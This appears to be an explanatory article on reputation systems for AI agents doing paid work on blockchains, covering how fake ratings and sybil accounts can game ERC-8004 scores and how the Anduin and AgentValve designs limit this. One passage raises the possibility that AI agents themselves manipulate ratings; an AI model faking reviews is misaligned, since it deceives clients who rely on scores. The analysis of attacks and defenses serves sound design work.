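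Fake ratings weaken an agent's reason to make an effort. Suppose an agent on Base has 20 ratings with an average of 95. It starts cutting corners, and five clients each give it a zero, which lowers its average to 76. The owner can bring the average back to 90 with 35 fake top scores, which cost about $0.09 in fees. If clients rely on the average, the owner can avoid losing future business by paying that fee.

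The records also don't identify who arranged the ratings. An agent can't refuse a rating, so the rater could be a stranger testing a program or trying to discredit a rival. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that most feedback comes from ordinary blockchain accounts and that agents rarely interact with each other. But a person, a simple script or an AI agent could be using an ordinary account, so the data can't show whether AI agents have learned to manipulate ratings or their owners have automated an existing form of manipulation.

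The motive for false ratings is also unclear. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received just $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of a rating, but still very little money to compete for. The researchers didn't study whether any client lost money by trusting a false score.

### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend giving each label a fixed scale and having the software use a median or a trimmed average, so one extreme score can't decide the result. They would also limit each reviewer's influence, and reviewers with the same funder would share a single limit. Each rating would have to refer to a payment or a completed task. They also suggest that reviewers put up a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating.

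Using the median rating helps most when an agent already has many ratings, because an attacker has to submit roughly that many to control it. For the average rated agent on Ethereum, that is two or three. Limiting the number of ratings from wallets with the same funder would stop the crudest schemes, but it could also block ratings from unrelated people who use the same exchange.

A payment requirement has a similar weakness, because an owner can pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the transaction fee. One owner could also fake an ERC-8183 job by using three accounts to act as client, provider and evaluator. To make fake ratings expensive, a system has to check whether the money went to someone outside the owner's control.

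### Following payments from providers a client already uses

*Anduin* is a system that tries to rate providers using only existing x402 payments. It starts from the providers that a client has already paid, finds other buyers who paid them, and looks at where else those buyers spent money.

Suppose a client has paid provider P $4. Buyer B has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider, Q. Buyer C has paid $1 to each of them. The client can reach Q by two routes:

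| Route | Smallest payment on the route |
|---|---|
| Client – P ($4) – B ($8) – Q ($8) | $4 |
| Client – P ($4) – C ($1) – Q ($1) | $1 |

If each payment is treated as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, the *maximum flow* is the most that could run from the client to Q at once. Here it is $4 rather than $5, because both routes begin with the same $4 pipe.

Suppose an attacker sets up provider X and a thousand fake buyers, and each buyer pays X $1,000. This costs the attacker only fees. But no fake buyer has paid P, so no route leads from the client to X, and X scores zero. If the fake buyers pay P a total of $3, X can score at most $3, however many accounts the attacker uses. In general, X's score can't exceed what the attacker has spent at providers the client already uses.

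The plain maximum flow is hard to manipulate, but it often can't rank good candidates against each other. In the example, no new provider can score more than $4, so many may tie. Ramji and colleagues therefore also tested an amplified version, which multiplies the client's payment to P by the number of buyers who have paid both P and the new provider. Two buyers have paid both P and Q, so the first pipe widens from $4 to $8, and Q scores $8.

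The ratings were tested on 813 buyers who each later tried a new provider. The table shows how often each method ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for all 813 buyers.

| Method | Correct provider ranked first | Cost of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who paid the provider | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count buyers who share a provider with the client | 23.2% | $358 |
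| Plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Amplified maximum flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Counting all payers looks safe from manipulation only because the most popular provider had a huge number of them. Reaching the top 25 by that method would cost just $310. The amplified flow was about as accurate as counting buyers with a shared provider, but manipulating it cost 23 times as much, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days.

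The protection is much weaker for an individual client. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291. The attacker would also receive any services it bought from honest providers, which could reduce the real cost.

The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls none of the providers the client already uses. Suppose the attacker controls one that the client has paid $4 for honest work. The attacker opens a second service and creates 100 fake buyers, each of which pays $4 to the original provider and $4 to the new service. At Ramji and colleagues' average fee of 1.7 cents per payment, the 200 payments cost $3.40 in fees. The amplified formula gives the new service a score of $400, while the plain maximum flow would still limit it to $4. A provider could therefore use its good work for a client to promote a careless service under another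 name.

Accuracy here means predicting what a buyer will pay for next, which isn't the same as finding good work. About half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment, so many payments may have been for disappointing first purchases. The 813 buyers were also unusual, since only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window paid anyone in the following month.

### Limiting how much a group can take

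*AgentValve* uses a similar network to decide whether a payment can go ahead. Each link limits how much one agent trusts another. A payment needs one or more routes with enough unused trust to cover it, and the system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback or a deadline passes.

Suppose only two honest agents extend trust to a group of accounts with one owner, and each extends $10. Every route from an honest client into the group has to cross one of those two trust links, so the group can hold at most $20 of honest clients' unresolved payments at any time. The limit stays at $20 even if the owner adds 10,000 accounts and lets them trust each other with any amount.

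After a good review, the system releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the provider, equal to the payment. A bad review permanently removes the reserved trust. If the buyer doesn't leave a review by the deadline, the system also releases the trust. The $20 limit therefore caps losses at any one time, not total losses over time. A provider whose clients don't notice poor work can keep taking $20 at a time, so the limit is least effective for credence goods.

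Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by giving bad reviews. *AgentValve* limits this damage by requiring them to pay honest providers first and by restricting the length of routes. If a route can have at most six links, dishonest buyers can destroy at most $5 of trust for each dollar they pay to honest providers.

### The price for honest newcomers

Both systems make it hard for an honest provider to get started. In *Anduin*, a client sees no rating for a new provider until another buyer who shares a provider with that client has paid the new one. A new client has no payment history, so it sees no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new clients start with a list of approved providers, which brings back the central gatekeeper that a public registry was supposed to avoid.

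In *AgentValve*, a new provider can buy its first trust from one of several agents that the system assumes to be honest. The fee equals the trust it receives and is not refundable. A provider that sells answers for one cent could pay ten cents and have ten unresolved sales at a time. A provider starting with a $500 job would have to pay $500, probably more than its profit on the job. A refundable deposit of the same size would cost an honest provider much less.

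The network can also have too few links to support honest trade. In a test with 100 payments on a network built from Ethereum transactions, 44% were too large for the existing trust to cover by any route. The system approved 13% of the payments under the strictest limits on routes and 50% under the loosest. In simulated networks with many more links, it approved nearly all payments when it could combine several long routes.

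The simplest kind of approved payment on Ethereum also costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in fees, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. For an honest provider that sells one-cent answers, these recurring fees would be a much bigger obstacle than the entry fee.
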